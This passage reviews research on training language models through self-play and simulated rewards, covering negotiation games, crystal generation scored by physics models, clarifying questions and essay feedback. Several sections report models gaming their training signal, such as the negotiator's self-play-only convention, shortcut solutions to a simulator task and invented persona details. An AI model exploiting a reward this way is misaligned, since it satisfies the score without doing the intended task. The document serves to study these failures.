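The most informative comparison gave GPT-3.5 a head start. Liao and colleagues first fine-tuned it on games with nonzero scores, using either 300 of the original human games or a similar number that GPT-4 had played with itself. They then ran the usual self-play loop. The column headings show where the head-start data came from:

| Stage | Cooperative, GPT-4 data: self-play | With people | Semi-competitive, GPT-4 data: self-play | With people | Semi-competitive, human data: self-play | With people |
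|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.7 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Head start | 11.3 | 11.0 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Round 1 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Round 2 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Round 3 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

The head start brought most of the improvement. In cooperative self-play it added 10.6 points, and later rounds never added more than another 0.1. Every column peaked in the first or second round and was lower in the third. The exact size of the later changes is uncertain because the human games work out at roughly 50 per model, so differences of around a point could easily be due to chance.

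The head start amounts to a first round of fine-tuning with the zero-scoring games removed. The untrained model's own first round used nearly the same filter, because its average score was close to zero. But the head-start games came from better players and included about 300 successes, compared with 34 in the untrained model's first round.

The model reached similar scores with or without a head start. Its best semi-competitive self-play scores were 5.8 from scratch and 5.8 or 6.2 with a head start. In the cooperative game they were 12.1 and 11.4. Ten rounds of self-play therefore brought the model to about the same level as one round of SFT on a few hundred good games plus a little refinement. As Liao and colleagues point out, self-play is still useful when no such games exist. But the 14-fold and 17-fold gains reflect how badly the model started more than how far self-play can take it.

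### Two failures

Liao and colleagues also tried two open-weight models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, but neither scored above zero often enough to improve in the first round. GPT-3.5, with about 34 agreements, nearly had the same problem. The obvious remedy is to train the model first on a few hundred games from another player, which supply the missing successes.

The failure in the strictly competitive game was more surprising, because self-play has its strongest theoretical support in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. With λ = −1, any unequal deal gives one player a negative reward, and that player would do better to refuse and take 0. Games with positive rewards were so rare that Liao and colleagues also kept agreements worth exactly zero. The model learned to agree with its copy more often, but it showed no significant improvement in the 100 games it played against GPT-4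 after each round. In preliminary tests, about 95 per cent of its games with people ended without a deal.

The cause was that the model had learned to list what the *other* player should receive, which worked only because both copies did it. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that she will take two hats and one ball. If both are copies of the model, Ana lists one book and two balls, while Ben lists two hats and one ball. The lists add up to the pool, so the game accepts the deal, although each player receives the other's share. If Ben were human, he would list his own share of one book and two balls. The lists would then contain two books, four balls and no hats, and both players would get 0.

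Playing with a copy of itself is therefore a weak test of whether a model communicates properly, because a mistake that both players share may never lower the score. Liao and colleagues think the model picked up the habit because it had so few successful games to train on that a few odd ones could shape its behaviour. They conclude that the starting model must already succeed reasonably often by the intended means.

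Later work suggests that strict competition does not itself prevent models from learning something useful through self-play. *SPIRAL* (2025) used online reinforcement learning to train models on several zero-sum games, including a simple negotiation, against continually improving versions of themselves. The training improved performance by up to 10 per cent across eight reasoning benchmarks, more than SFT on 25,000 expert game trajectories did. These gains in reasoning are not evidence that the models negotiate better with people.

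### Learning to bargain

Other projects since 2025 have started with models that could already reach agreements, which makes it easier to see whether training improves the deals. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on six negotiation games. In each of four rounds, the model being trained held 400 conversations with a copy of the original model, which stayed unchanged throughout.

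They compared several methods on new scenarios. The scores below reward good deals and also favour reaching them in fewer turns:

| Method | Deal or No Deal | Average of six games |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| SFT on dialogues that ended in agreement | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| KTO, with agreement as the label | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| IterPO | 0.70 | 0.62 |

IterPO, their own method, trains a second model to predict the eventual reward from each message the negotiator might send. GRPO then makes messages with higher predicted rewards more likely. In Deal or No Deal, the trained negotiator revealed its private values less often, made more use of what its partner had said, and traded objects it valued little for ones it valued more. Liao and colleagues had looked for this kind of strategy without success.

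The comparison somewhat understates what SFT can do, because Jiang and colleagues kept every dialogue that ended in agreement, however poor the deal, whereas Liao and colleagues kept only above-average results. KTO also learned only from whether the players agreed, yet it did better than SFT, probably because it could use the dialogues that ended without agreement. The plateau appeared here too. In two of the games, the agreement rate rose above 95 per cent after the first round, and later progress depended on getting better deals. All these scores come from play with the simulated partner, so they don't show whether the tactics would work on people.

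SFT can also teach a model to hold out for more. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models to haggle over a price. The buyer has a secret maximum and the seller a secret minimum, and the gap between them is the surplus that a deal divides. SFT on simulated negotiations roughly doubled the trained model's share of the surplus but made deals less frequent. GRPO against a fixed opponent then restored the deal rate but lost some of the gain in surplus. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, where the starting model could barely complete a game, SFT made agreement more frequent. A single average score can hide a trade-off between the deal rate and the quality of the deals, so it helps to report them separately.

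### Dialogue games beyond negotiation

Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025), in *Playpen*, tested the same training methods on a wider set of conversational games, such as Taboo and the word-guessing game Wordle. Their score multiplies the percentage of games that a model plays without breaking the rules by the quality of its play in those games. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the results were:

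| Training | New rounds of trained games | Games absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 |
| SFT on successful games | 40.1 | 22.5 |
| SFT, then DPO on whole dialogues | 32.3 | 19.5 |
| SFT, then DPO on single turns | 33.3 | 21.0 |
| GRPO alone | 24.9 | 33.9 |

SFT doubled the smaller model's score on familiar games but did not help on unfamiliar ones, while GRPO produced a smaller gain on familiar games and a larger one on unfamiliar games. A 70-billion-parameter model did improve on unfamiliar games after SFT, from 47.4 to 54.4, so the smaller model's lack of improvement on them may be partly due to its size.

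DPO lowered the scores, whereas in ETO it improved on SFT. This may be because ETO used the agent's own failed runs, while Horst and colleagues drew on an archive of games by many different models, so their pairs may have corrected mistakes that their model seldom made. They themselves suspect that DPO lowered the probability of the better outputs along with that of the worse ones.

Li (2026), in *Acquire, Repair, Preserve*, got more from DPO by targeting specific mistakes. SFT on successful games raised a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's score from 13.1 to 43.9 on a set of 14 games, but the model still made basic errors in Wordle, such as repeating a guess the game had just rejected. Li built preference pairs that each contrasted one such error with a valid guess at the same point in the game. Two passes of DPO, each aimed at different errors, brought the overall score to 46.8 and then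 45.5. For a third pass, Li had the model play Wordle itself, let each game branch at an early guess, and paired the guesses that led to the highest and lowest scores. This raised the overall score to 48.5. Only the first pass raised the score both here and in a controlled rerun, and Li treats differences of a few points with caution. An earlier attempt at DPO on whole dialogues scored 12.4 because the model began adding chatty introductions that broke the games' format rules.

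As with GPT-3.5, much of the gain came from learning to follow the rules. In the final evaluation, Li's model played 79 per cent of the public games without breaking the rules, up from 27 per cent, while the quality of its play rose from 39 to 50. On unfamiliar types of game, it followed the rules slightly less often than before training, and its overall score reached only 7.9.

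## Crystal structures scored by a physics model

Accurately calculating whether a proposed crystal is stable takes too long to do for tens of thousands of candidates per round. *PLaID++* (Xu, Desai and colleagues, 2025) therefore scored crystals with a neural network that approximates the physics calculation, and used those scores for repeated rounds of DPO. These scores are estimates, whereas fixed rules gave every run in the shops and negotiation games an exact score.

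The starting model was Qwen-2.5 7B, a general-purpose language model from 2024. Supervised fine-tuning on 45,231 known inorganic crystals taught it to write crystals as text. The goal was to generate many different, previously unknown, stable crystals for researchers to investigate. A model that writes one excellent crystal 10,000 times is useless for this purpose, whereas a shopping agent can earn full marks by buying the right shoe the same way every time.

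### Energy above the hull

Every arrangement of atoms has an energy, and atoms tend towards arrangements with lower energy. To judge a candidate crystal, researchers calculate the lowest energy the same atoms could have as a known compound or a mixture of known compounds. The candidate's energy above the hull is how far its own energy exceeds that minimum, in electronvolts (eV) per atom. The hull is the boundary that joins the lowest-energy known compounds on a graph of energy against composition.

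Diamond sits slightly above the hull because the same carbon atoms have a lower energy as graphite. It still lasts indefinitely in practice, and chemists can often make such metastable materials. A value of zero or below means no known alternative has a lower energy.

Suppose known compounds put the hull at −1.50 eV per atom for some mix of elements. Of three invented crystals, A at −1.52 is 0.02 below the hull, B at −1.46 is 0.04 above it, and C at −1.20 is 0.30 above it.

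Researchers usually calculate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics. During training, Xu and colleagues replaced it with eqV2, a machine-learned interatomic potential, which predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. Software moves the atoms along those forces until they settle, then compares the final energy with a database of known materials. DFT took 12 hours for 1,000 crystals, whereas potentials of this kind take about 5 hours for 10,000. At those speeds, scoring one round of training takes about 8.5 hours with a potential and would take about 8.5 days with DFT.

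### From energies to preference pairs

Xu and colleagues sorted the crystals into three buckets:

| Bucket | Energy above the hull, eV per atom | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0 or below | A |
| Metastable | above 0, up to 0.08 | B |
| Unstable | above 0.08 | C |

Each pair consists of two of the model's crystals from different buckets. The prompt asks for a description of a bulk material, with the text of the more stable crystal as the better output and the text of the less stable one as the worse. The prompt names no elements, so the two crystals need not have any in common. Each stable crystal goes into one pair with a metastable crystal and two with unstable ones, and each metastable crystal goes into two pairs with unstable ones.

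The buckets keep small errors in the predicted energies out of the training data. DPO ignores the size of the energy gap between two crystals, so with pairs built from raw energies it would treat a preference for a crystal at 0.020 over one at 0.021 the same as a preference for A over C. The potential, eqV2, isn't accurate enough for such fine distinctions. Xu and colleagues compared it with DFT on crystals near the hull. Only 59 per cent of the crystals that eqV2 classed as stable were stable according to DFT, but 91.5 per cent of those it placed at 0.08 or below were also in that range according to DFT. Pairs in which the rejected crystal is unstable are therefore fairly reliable, while pairs of a stable and a metastable crystal are noisier.

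The middle bucket, for metastable crystals, also helps in the first rounds, when the model generates few stable crystals. If only stable crystals could be the preferred example in a pair, the model would have few pairs to learn from in those rounds. Using three buckets worked better than using two, with stable and metastable crystals grouped together.

Two further kinds of pair cover novelty and symmetry. For novelty, a stable crystal that matches nothing in the training data is preferred to a stable one that matches a training example. For symmetry, the prompt specifies a space group, the set of rotations, reflections and shifts that leave a crystal unchanged. A stable or metastable crystal in the requested group is preferred to one in the wrong group.

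In each round, the model generates 10,000 crystals with no requested symmetry and 1,000 for each of seven space groups. These 17,000 crystals yield 10,000 to 20,000 preference pairs for one pass of DPO with β = 0.1. The updated model generates the next batch and becomes the next reference model. Keeping the SFT model as the reference throughout gave worse results.

### Gains over fine-tuning alone

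Xu and colleagues evaluated each model on 10,000 new crystals, using a different potential called eSEN. Their main measure is the percentage of crystals that are stable, unique (copies count only once) and novel (not in the training data). The final column below divides this percentage by the stability rate to give the share of stable crystals that were also unique and novel.

| Model | Stable, % | Stable, unique and novel, % | Useful share of stable crystals, % |
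|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate format, SFT | 7.20 | 2.81 | 39 |
| Symmetry format, SFT | 7.17 | 3.58 | 50 |
| Repeated filtered fine-tuning | 9.85 | 4.13 | 42 |
| Symmetry format, simpler DPO | 15.59 | 6.25 | 40 |
| Symmetry format, full method | 22.27 | 7.74 | 35 |

Fine-tuning alone gave a joint rate of 3.58 per cent, and the full method raised it to 7.74 per cent, a relative gain of about 115 per cent. The best earlier system in the comparison, a diffusion model designed for molecules and materials, reached 5.3 per cent.

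Filtered fine-tuning on the model's own stable and metastable crystals gained much less than DPO, although it used the same number of rounds and samples. The comparison may be a little unfair, because both methods used the DPO learning rate, a tenth of the rate in the original SFT, and filtered fine-tuning might have done better with a higher rate.

When the prompt requested one of the seven space groups, DPO improved on fine-tuning by about 50 per cent. Training on the symmetry pairs alone gave a gain of only 22 per cent, so the pairs from unrestricted prompts helped here too. Groups with fewer than 400 examples in the original training data improved little, and some got slightly worse. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that DPO mostly amplifies what the model can already do. But the trained model also improved by an average of 20 per cent on eight space groups that the DPO prompts never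 requested.

### More stable crystals, fewer different ones

The first text format listed the coordinates of every atom, and with it the loop went wrong:

| Coordinate format | Stable, % | Stable, unique and novel, % | Useful share of stable crystals, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.20 | 2.81 | 39 |
| Round 1 | 10.35 | 2.93 | 28 |
| Round 2 | 13.47 | 2.23 | 17 |
| Round 3 | 15.94 | 1.69 | 11 |

Out of 10,000 crystals, the number of stable ones rose from 720 to 1,594, while the number of useful ones fell from 281 to 169. (The paper elsewhere gives the stability rate after the third round as 13.94 per cent, which would not change the pattern.) Anyone following only the stability score would have seen progress in every round and missed that the joint rate rose very slightly in the first round and fell in the next two.

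This is mode collapse, and the training signal does little to prevent it. A preference pair rewards a crystal for being stable whether the model has generated it once or 50 times. If a model favours a few stable crystals, they appear often in its samples and so often win pairs, and DPO makes them more likely still. Replacing the reference model each round also means that training no longer keeps the model close to the more varied SFT model. Pairs that reward novelty can't solve the problem alone, because a crystal absent from the training data still counts as novel however often the model repeats it. Uniqueness is a property of a whole batch, so it is hard to express as a preference between two crystals.

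Xu and colleagues reduced the collapse by changing the text format to include the crystal's symmetry and by raising the sampling temperature as training went on.

The symmetry format names the space group and lists only the atoms that the symmetry operations can't produce from others. One of the model's crystals contains four atoms each of holmium, aluminium and nickel. The symmetry format describes these atoms in three lines, where the coordinate format would need twelve. Each of the three lines has a label such as "4c", which means that symmetry places the atom at four equivalent sites. In its lay summary, *PLaID++* compares this to unfolding a small wedge of a snowflake into the whole pattern.

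After SFT, the two formats gave almost equal stability, but the symmetry format's joint rate was about a quarter higher. After DPO, its joint rate was 6.25 per cent, against 1.69 for the coordinate format. Xu and colleagues suggest that a small change to the symmetry text produces a meaningfully different crystal. Replacing nickel with another element in the text, for instance, changes four atoms at once. In the coordinate format, a small change may only move one atom slightly, leaving a crystal that the matching software treats as a copy. This is plausible, but the experiment compared whole formats and didn't isolate the cause.

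Structured formats also helped when Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to design vehicles and catapults for a physics-based building game, in *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*. Descriptions that attached each part to a parent part worked much better than lists of coordinates, in which a small error could disconnect the machine. They compared whether the designs worked, so their result supports using structured formats in general but not the claim that these formats preserve variety.

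Raising the sampling temperature makes the probabilities of the possible next tokens more even. If two tokens have chances of 90 and 10 per cent at a temperature of 1.0, their chances become about 83 and 17 per cent at 1.4. Generating a crystal involves many such choices, so unusual combinations become considerably more common. More of the samples are also invalid or unstable, so a high temperature suits later rounds better, once the model writes stable crystals more often. Xu and colleagues raised the temperature by 0.2 every two rounds.

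With these increases, the joint rate kept improving over successive rounds, whereas without them it began to fall after three or four rounds, even with the symmetry format, while stability kept rising. The increases slowed the loss of variety but did not stop it. The useful share of stable crystals fell from 50 per cent after SFT to 35 per cent in the final model, and the joint rate rose only because stability roughly tripled.

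### Checking the scorer

Using eSEN for the evaluation gives some protection against errors in the training scores, since a crystal that scored well only because of an error in eqV2 should score worse with a different network. But both networks were trained on quantum-mechanical calculations, so they could share some errors.

Xu and colleagues therefore ran DFT on 1,000 crystals from the final model. By DFT, 19.1 per cent were stable, compared with 22.27 per cent of the larger sample by eSEN. The true rate was probably a little lower than eSEN's estimate, although sampling error alone gives the DFT figure a margin of more than two points either way. For individual crystals near the hull, eSEN's energies tracked DFT better than eqV2's did, with an R² (the share of the variation explained) of 0.84 for eSEN and 0.68 for eqV2.

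The joint rate was 13 per cent under DFT, measured on 1,000 crystals, and 7.74 per cent under eSEN, measured on 10,000. A smaller batch contains fewer repeats, so more of its stable crystals count as unique, and the higher DFT rate does not mean that eSEN underestimated stability. The figures also give a sense of how repetitive the final model is, since they imply that ten times as many attempts yield only about six times as many useful crystals, roughly 130 from the first 1,000 and 774 from 10,000.

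The DFT calculations covered only the final model, so they confirm the stability rate it reached but not the size of its gain over SFT. The gain would be illusory only if eSEN had underestimated the SFT model's rate by more than half, and nothing in the comparison suggests an error that large. A low energy doesn't show whether or how a laboratory could make the crystals.

### Switching to online reinforcement learning after SFT

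Xu and colleagues chose DPO partly because checking crystals for stability and duplicates is slow, and they left GRPO for future work. Other projects with faster simulators have used it. van Dijk and Vrkic (2026), in *SCIDESIGNBENCH*, assembled 520 design tasks from 14 scientific fields, each with a program that scores the result. For three of the fields they trained Qwen3-8B, first by SFT on designs that had passed the simulator and then by GRPO with the simulator's score as the reward:

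| Task | After SFT, % | After GRPO, % |
|---|---|---|
| Modify a drug molecule to meet property targets | 30 | 41 |
| Choose a dose and schedule for target blood levels | 24 | 36 |
| Modify a molecule to bind to a protein | 42 | 59 |

GRPO clearly brought gains that SFT on approved designs had not. The best results for the first two tasks came at steps 700 and 600 of 800-step runs, so training beyond those points brought no further improvement. On the protein task, success rose from 60 to 88 per cent at the easiest of four difficulty levels and stayed at zero at the hardest. This resembles the weak results for rare space groups, where the model also had few successes to learn from.

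These figures don't show whether GRPO would beat DPO on crystals. Van Dijk and Vrkic did not test DPO, and their tasks reward a correct design for each goal but not variety across a large batch, so a narrowing of the model's designs could go unnoticed. They saw no sign of the model exploiting the scorers, but they warn that scorers fitted to data can be exploited and that success in their simplified simulators may not carry over to more accurate ones. They did not run a check comparable to the DFT calculations.

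Ding and Do (2026), in *NeutronGym*, used a simulator that traces individual neutrons through a scientific instrument and needs no learned approximation of the physics. In their main task, a model sets the dimensions of a neutron guide, a channel that carries a beam, so that the beam's width and spread are within 5 per cent of their targets. The model has ten turns to propose settings and see the results.

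Filtered fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate from 40.3 to 31.3 per cent in an early version of the environment. Ding and Do suggest that copying successful turns taught the model moves that were right in those situations but wrong in others. However, the environment was mislabelling part of the feedback at the time and they did not repeat the run, which weakens the evidence. On the later guide task, GRPO raised success from 11.3 to 76.7 per cent, and a repeat with a different random seed reached 69.0. GRPO's training data included situations from failed attempts as well as successful ones. Several much larger models pass 98 or 99 per cent of the same tasks without any training, so the experiment is mainly useful for studying how training behaves.

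Most of the GRPO gain depended on partial credit. With a pass-or-fail reward, success reached only 16.7 per cent. Typically, fewer than one in eight groups of attempts contained the differences in score that GRPO needs, compared with five to seven in eight with partial credit. This is consistent with a more general formula that relates the possible gain to the variance of the scores.

The simulator for an earlier guide task was accurate, but the task didn't require the design skill that Ding and Do wanted to measure. GRPO raised the model's score from 18.0 to 98.7 per cent. They then found that a simple rule, which copied two limits from the prompt, passed 96.3 per cent of the time without any model.

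Training for too long also reduced success on a set of held-out guide tasks. Success was 50.0 per cent after 120 updates, 73.0 after 220 and 56.7 after 340, although the reward on the training tasks kept rising. Choosing a model by its training reward would therefore have meant keeping the last one, which scored about 16 points lower than the model at 220 updates. This was a single run, so the peak could come at a different point with another seed.

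## Questions and writing advice scored by how a simulated person responds

The value of a question to a user or a comment on a student's essay depends on what the person does next. Two projects therefore scored such outputs by using a language model to simulate that next step. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) used repeated SFT to train a model to ask useful questions, and *Closing the Loop* (Nair, Tan and colleagues, 2024) used repeated DPO to train a model to review essays.

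### Scoring a question by the answer it makes possible

People often leave out things an assistant needs to know. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe may not mention being vegetarian. Andukuri and colleagues wanted a model to ask before answering, and set up the task with three models:

- The questioner, Mistral 7B, sees only the user's request. This is the model in training.
- The role-player, Mixtral 8x7B, sees the request and a persona (a short invented biography), and answers questions in character.
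- The oracle, GPT-4, sees the request and the persona, and writes an ideal answer without any conversation.

For each combination of request and persona, the questioner and role-player held ten conversations of up to three questions each. The score of a conversation $s$ was:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log p_{\text{base}}(g \mid t, s)$$

Here $t$ is the request, $g$ is the ideal answer, and $p_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the original, untrained questioner assigns to $g$ after reading the conversation. A conversation therefore scores well if it draws out information that makes the ideal answer easier to predict.

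One persona, Zara, is a reticent astrophysicist at a research facility in the Andes who sails to relax. She asks how to prepare for a job interview. The oracle's ideal answer is that she should review her latest research, check her internet connection because the interview will probably be online, and find a routine that calms her the way sailing does.

The original model asked Zara about the industry, the role and the company culture, then gave ten mostly generic tips, such as dressing professionally. After training, the model asked about her background, strengths and weaknesses. The simulated Zara replied that she sometimes struggled to explain her ideas in non-technical language, and the model's first suggestion was to practise doing so.

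In each round, Andukuri and colleagues simulated ten conversations for each of 12,500 combinations of request and persona, or 125,000 in total. They kept the best conversation for each combination, added an answer from the previous round's model to the end, and fine-tuned the original Mistral model on the questions, masking the role-player's replies. The rounds alternated between two sets of requests and personas, so the third round used the same set as the first.

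### Better questions and better answers

GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, using new requests and personas. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement. The trained model won 72 per cent of comparisons after two rounds, and the third round brought no further gain. Andukuri and colleagues also tried other role-players, and tested the questions separately by having the original model write both answers:

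| Role-player | Model answering after the trained model's questions | Best win rate, % | Reached after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B, as in training | trained | 72 | round 2 |
| Mistral 7B | trained | 65 | round 2 |
| Gemma 7B | trained | 62 | round 1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | original | 57 | round 2 |

Each figure comes from about 300 comparisons, so the margin of error is roughly five points either way. Some of the drop from 72 to 65 could be chance, but the results suggest that part of the gain was specific to the role-player used in training.

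In the last row, the original model wrote both answers, so only the questions differed. Answers based on the trained model's questions won only 57 per cent of the time, and this fell back to 50 per cent after the third round. Better questions may therefore explain about a third of the 22-point gain over chance. Andukuri and colleagues attribute the rest to the trained model having learned to use what the user said.

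The score used to select conversations kept rising over the rounds. By the third round, the new questions made the ideal answers more probable under the original model but no longer helped it write better answers, so the rising score was a poor guide to whether users would benefit.

Some of the rise in the score also depended little on the individual user. When the role-player answered as the wrong persona, the score still increased over the rounds but stayed much lower. Andukuri and colleagues point out that the personas overlap, so a bistro owner's replies, for example, may help with an answer for a criminal profiler who enjoys cooking.

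Using a stronger model as the oracle made little difference to the win rate. After one round, it was 65 per cent with Llama 3 8B in all three roles and 66 per cent when GPT-4 wrote the ideal answers.

### Forgetting how to answer

In another version, Andukuri and colleagues trained on the selected questions without adding answers. The win rate fell over the rounds because the model lost the ability to answer. For example, after Zara described her background, it replied with a question about how she planned to highlight her research experience and bring her sailing into the interview.

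The cause was narrow selection: the assistant asked a question in every turn of the training examples, so the model had no example of when to stop asking. The same weights produce both questions and answers, so this training also changed what the model did when it should have answered.

This problem could not show up in the score, which measured how well the *original* model could predict the ideal answer, so good questions still earned high scores after the trained model had stopped giving answers. The score rose over the rounds in this version too and was only slightly lower than under the full method.

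Adding answers from the previous round's model to the training data fixed the problem. These answers didn't have to be especially good, because they were there mainly to keep examples of answering in the data. They are a practical substitute for a penalty on how far the model's answers move from those of the previous round.

Training on GPT-4's ideal answers instead did not improve the win rate, which fell at first and then settled at 50 per cent. GPT-4 had read the personas, so its answers included details that had never come up in the conversations. The questioner learned to include such details even when it had to invent them. For example, it advised Zara to draw on her experience as a writer and to practise her interview answers with her pet python, Nimbus, although she is not a writer and her persona does not mention a python.

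### Adding DPO to the same task

Dou and Liu (2026), in *TO-GATE*, returned to this task and also used the worst conversation in each group of ten. In every round, they ran SFT on the best conversation and its answer, then DPO on the best and worst. The DPO loss had separate terms for questions and answers, and weighted the answers twice as heavily. They started each round from the latest model, whereas Andukuri and colleagues restarted each time.

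They ran four rounds and reported the best model from each method:

| Training | Mistral 7B: win rate, % | Gemma 7B: win rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only (STaR-GATE) | 73.8 | 77.8 |
| DPO only | 61.3 | 56.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 83.2 | 81.5 |

DPO worked best after SFT, as it did for the shopping agent. But here DPO alone also improved on the untrained model, perhaps because that model could already ask reasonable questions, whereas the untrained shopping agent rarely made a good purchase.

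These win rates average two rounds of judging by GPT-4, one for each order of the answers, because the order made a large difference. The SFT-only Mistral model won 82.0 per cent of comparisons when its answer came first and 65.7 per cent when it came second. Andukuri and colleagues had randomised the order, which should give a similar average. Their 72 per cent is close to Dou and Liu's 73.8.

Most of the gain again came early. The combined method reached 78.7 per cent after one round, and the best of the four rounds was only 4.5 points higher. Question quality peaked in the third round, but after the second round, better questions no longer reliably led to better answers. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) also identifies answering after clarification as the bottleneck in multi-turn question answering.

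A useful assistant must also decide whether to ask a question. Andukuri and colleagues' questioner didn't learn this, because the researchers instructed it to ask and set the number of questions in advance. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) trains this decision in a separate stage. The model first learns through SFT how to ask questions while reasoning, and GRPO with a simulated user then rewards accurate answers and efficient questioning.

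### Scoring a review by the revision it produces

Nair and colleagues used an assignment from an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. Students wrote to San Francisco's Board of Supervisors to oppose either a tax or a ban on automation, received three peer reviews, and revised their letters. The researchers used 291 of the 363 sets of drafts, reviews and revisions for training and the other 72 for testing.

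SFT on the students' reviews taught one copy of Llama 3 8B to review drafts. A second copy learned from the students' revisions to act as a simulated student, which rewrites a draft in response to a review. Nair and colleagues then improved the reviewer with a method they call PROF. For each draft, a round has four steps:

1. The reviewer writes five different reviews.
2. The simulated student revises the draft in response to each one.
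3. GPT-4 grades the five revised letters using the course's marking criteria.
4. The reviews that led to the best and worst letters become a preference pair for DPO.

All five revisions start from the same draft, so the best letter is also the one that improved most. Nair and colleagues ran three rounds with β = 0.1, using the latest reviewer as the reference model in each round.

Over the rounds, the reviewer offered less praise and more solutions. Specific suggestions, such as a peer's comment that one letter had named the wrong cause of an economic loss, tend to score higher than "Good job!" because the simulated student can act on them. Nair and colleagues cite research in which praise had little effect on students' performance. Still, a score based on one simulated revision can't measure whether encouragement keeps a real student interested in the course.

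The reviewer also adapted to how its simulated student revised. At a sampling temperature of 0.7, the student made few changes, and the reviewer learned to propose many more solutions. At 1.0, the student made many changes, some of them harmful, and the number of proposed solutions grew least. This adaptation helps real students only to the extent that they revise as the simulated student does.

### Small gains with a different simulated student

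Nair and colleagues tested the reviewers mainly with a simulated student based on GPT-3.5, not the Llama student used in training, because a model can learn to exploit the student it trains with. The table gives the average grade of the revised letters, out of 100, for both students. The temperatures shown are the Llama student's during training, and each grade is an average over three test temperatures.

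| Reviewer | GPT-3.5 student: 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.0 | Llama student: 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 79.4 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| Round 1 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 77.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Round 2 | 78.9 | 77.5 | 79.3 | 76.1 | 75.4 | 73.7 |
| Round 3 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 75.8 | 75.4 |

With the Llama student, eight of the nine DPO models beat SFT, by up to 2.4 points. With the GPT-3.5 student, only two did, both from the first round, and the larger gain was 0.6 points. On a test set of 72 essays, a gain that small is weak evidence that DPO produced more useful reviews.

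Nair and colleagues emphasise that their reviewers outperformed GPT-4, which scored 77.0 with the GPT-3.5 student when prompted with example reviews. Most of that advantage did not come from DPO, since SFT on the peer reviews alone scored 79.4. With the Llama student, however, GPT-4's reviews averaged 76.6, slightly above every version of PROF.

The reviews improved more clearly on a measure that training had not targeted. GPT-4 rated them on qualities such as encouraging active learning and addressing misconceptions. At a training temperature of 0.85, the average rose from 63.1 after SFT to 70.6, 71.6 and 72.4 over the three rounds. GPT-4's own reviews scored 72.5. Across 21 essays, these ratings correlated only moderately (0.40) with those of two human annotators.

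The grades of the revised letters have a similar weakness. Nair and colleagues compared GPT-4's grades with the course instructors' and found a mean squared error of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1. They consider this close agreement, but it corresponds to a typical error of about 29 points out of 100. Some of that error will cancel in an average or affect all revisions of a draft equally. The rest could easily change which of five similar letters gets the highest grade, and so which review DPO trains the model to prefer.

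### Simulated and real revisions

To compare the simulated students with real ones, a human annotator counted changes in revisions of ten essays. A faithful change carries out a suggestion in the review, while an unfaithful one goes beyond it.

| Student | Faithful changes per essay | Unfaithful changes per essay |
|---|---|---|
| Real students | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Llama, temperature 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
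| Llama, temperature 0.85 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama, temperature 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5, temperature 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3.5, temperature 0.85 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5, temperature 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Real students acted on more suggestions than any simulated student did, and GPT-4 gave the real students' revised letters higher grades. In one example, the Llama student weakened the argument by deleting a sentence about how automation would affect the market for goods. The real student kept the point and added that automation would displace workers, the opposite of what the policy's supporters wanted.

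Nair and colleagues consider the simulated students' weaker revisions useful because they make the reviewer's task harder. But a student that ignores good suggestions and makes unrelated changes also makes the scores less informative. At a temperature of 1.0, more than half of the Llama student's changes had no basis in the review, so its letter could improve or worsen for reasons the reviewer did not control.

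Giving the simulated student a review of someone else's essay would help measure this problem. If the revised letter improved almost as much, the score would mostly reflect the simulated student's own writing ability. Nair and colleagues did not report such a test, and they did not give the trained reviewer's comments to real students.

### Simulated students who abandon their mistakes

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, ran a similar check on simulated maths students. They gave a language model a problem and a wrong answer, told it to act as a student who believed the answer, and then supplied one of three kinds of teacher feedback:

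- Targeted feedback addresses the misconception behind the wrong answer.
- Misaligned feedback addresses a different misconception.
- Generic feedback states only that the answer is wrong and invites another try.

A student with a real misconception should correct the answer mainly after targeted feedback. The selective flip score measures this as $F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$, where the terms are the shares of answers corrected after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. The score is 1 if targeted feedback always works and the other two never do, and 0 if targeted feedback works only as well as the average of the other two.

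Seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters all scored close to zero. These are four of the results on a set of arithmetic problems:

| Simulated student | Corrected after targeted feedback, % | Misaligned, % | Generic, % | Selective flip score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 68 | 59 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91 | 89 | 73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94 | 93 | 92 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96 | 94 | 93 | 0.02 |

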